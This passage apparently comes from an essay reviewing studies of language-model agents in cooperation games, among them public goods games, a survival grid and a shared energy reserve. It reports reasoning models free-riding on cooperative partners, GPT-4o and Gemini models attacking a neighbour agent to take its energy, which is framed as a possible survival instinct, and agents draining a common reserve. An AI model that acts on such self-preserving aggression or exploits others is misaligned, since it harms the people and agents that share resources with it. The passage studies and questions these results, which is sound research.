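Some newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This makes them better at mathematics, but *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) found that it also makes them less cooperative. In the paper's public goods game, four players start with 100 points each, which they can keep or put into a common fund. The fund doubles and the players divide it equally, so a contribution of 100 points becomes 200, but only 50 come back to the contributor. Each player therefore does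 better by contributing nothing, though if all four contributed, each would end up with 200 points.

GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out fifteen steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. The table compares how often four pairs of models, each with an ordinary version and one designed to reason, contributed in 100 trials per model.

| | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
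|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

The reasoning version contributed less in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3 usually kept its points even without extra reasoning, and Claude hardly changed, so reasoning doesn't make every cooperative model selfish.

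Li and Shirado also had groups of four play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mixture of GPT-4o and o1. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. (These seem to be the group's gains on top of the points it received each round, in which case the maximum is 4,000.) In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less. GPT-4o also contributed less in these groups as the rounds went on. This matches the pattern in step 4, where choices that benefit each agent leave the group worse off.

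This doesn't show that o1 cares less about others than GPT-4o does. The textbook answer to a public goods game played once is to contribute nothing, and a model that reasons carefully may be more likely to give that answer. GPT-4o's generosity may not reflect concern for others either. Li and Shirado suggest that it comes from training in which people reward models for being cooperative.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) added sanctions. Seven copies of a model play fifteen rounds. In each round, every agent gets 20 tokens to contribute or keep. Contributions grow by 60 per cent before the group divides them. Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend 1 token to give another member 1 token or take 3 away from them. The researchers ran most models five times,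 but ran o1-preview and one version of o3-mini only once because of the cost.

The reasoning models again did worse on the whole. Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always chose the group with sanctions. People in an earlier experiment with the same design had contributed 18.3. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 and chose sanctions only 28 per cent of the time. People punished more than they rewarded, whereas every model rewarded more than it punished, and GPT-4o almost never punished.

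Most of the models that chose sanctions also contributed a lot, but it's hard to tell whether this supports step 5 because the agents chose their own groups. Sanctions may have made them cooperate, or cooperative models may have been more likely to choose sanctions. One version of o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and still contributed only about 11 tokens. Assigning agents to groups at random would be a better test.

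The evidence on whether reasoning models punish less often is also mixed. In one of Li and Shirado's games, a bystander can pay to punish a player who has taken points from someone else. GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and the reasoning model o1 in only 59, but DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished in all 100, slightly more often than the ordinary V3.

### Two agents and no food

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where they use up energy at every step and die when it runs out. The setup is based on Sugarscape, a well-known simulation from the 1990s. Masumori and Ikegami gave the agents no goal in the prompt, but told them that they could share energy or kill other agents to take their energy.

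In the harshest test, two agents stand next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests that each model had only about six trials. The difference between 50 and 83 per cent could therefore come from two trials.

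The researchers then added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" to the prompt. GPT-4o's rate of attack fell from 83 to 17 per cent, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50 per cent. Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that GPT-4o's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, which it doesn't apply to a game. A simpler explanation is that the model continues whatever kind of story it is given, and people in survival stories are more ruthless than people playing games.

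Even if the instinct were genuine, this test would provide little evidence about step 4. An agent with 20 units can survive about 20 steps. If it kills its neighbour, it can survive about 40, but it still dies unless food arrives from outside. That is closer to Hume's shipwreck than to moderate scarcity, and Hume didn't expect rules about property to hold in a shipwreck. In larger simulations with plenty of food, some models shared a good deal, but those simulations also had many more agents and lasted much longer, so the amount of food wasn't the only difference.

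### Changing only the scarcity

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) isolates scarcity much better, because its main conditions differ only in how fast a shared electricity reserve refills. Four copies of one model (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3) act as electricity users who have a surplus by day and need more at night. They can draw on the reserve, which partly refills each round, but more slowly if they run it too low. Each agent is prompted to keep its own supply going, and can't talk to the others or see what they have taken.

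All three models preserved the reserve when the group demanded no more than the reserve could replace in a round. When demand was 10 or 20 per cent above that level, all three ran the reserve down. This hurt the agents themselves by leaving them less for later rounds.

At the higher level of scarcity, the agents needed 1.2 times the most that the reserve could replace. Their requests in the first twelve rounds averaged 1.21 times that amount, so on average they asked for almost exactly what they needed, though the three models ranged from 1.04 to 1.48. Perhaps they also asked for what they needed in the easier conditions, and the reserve survived there only because their needs were small enough. If so, they lacked restraint in every condition, but it showed only when resources were scarce, much as we would expect from step 4.

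But selfishness alone doesn't explain the failure. The researchers calculated that purely self-interested users would preserve the reserve if they valued each round's supply at 95 per cent of the previous round's. The agents behaved more like users who hardly think about later rounds. As in the fishing game, self-interested users with more foresight would have done better.

### Contributing when there is no danger

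Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found almost the opposite problem in five other recent models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In the game they used, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, a disaster may destroy all of it. The researchers ran 3,950 games, ten for each combination of conditions, and varied the risk of disaster from zero to certainty.

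A player who contributes an equal share of the target gives up 20 units and keeps 20. If the risk of disaster is 10 per cent, players who contribute nothing keep 36 units on average, so the group does better by ignoring the target. Meeting the target leaves players better off on average only when the risk is above 50 per cent. But four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share at every risk above zero, and four of the five contributed even when the risk was zero.

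Contributions at zero risk are a useful test because the units are simply lost, so neither self-interest nor concern for the other players can explain them. The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, but more neutral wording made little difference. Most models did contribute less when told that only their own final payoff mattered. In separate questions, several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher payoff at each level of risk, but then kept contributing much as before. They seem to have been following a habit of contributing an equal share. Such a habit could be valuable when the risk is real, but an observer who saw only games with a real risk might easily mistake it for concern for the other players.

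Differences in the prompts could explain why the models in the energy study seemed greedy and these ones seemed generous. OpenAI, Google and xAI each have a model in both studies, but the energy study's prompt told agents to protect their own supply and gave them no target for the group, while the other prompt gave them a target that divided neatly into equal shares. So neither study measures anything like the number *s*, a fixed weight that a model gives to others. To measure that, researchers would have to put the same models in both situations and vary the instructions.

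Most of these experiments also use groups of copies of one model, which may cooperate only because they all have the same habit. When Huynh and colleagues mixed two models, a single agent that stopped contributing in the last round could make a group miss its target even if everyone else had contributed exactly their share. The agent that contributes least in a group also ends up with the most, unless the group misses its target and disaster is certain to follow.

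The researchers used the results of the mixed games to calculate which models would spread if agents copied those that earned more. In a population of six agents that all played together, the model that contributed least did best, and groups reached the target less often. In a population of thirty that formed new groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its share did best when the risk was moderate or high. A company that compares its agents only with their teammates could therefore keep the free-riders, even if it would earn more from agents that contribute their share.
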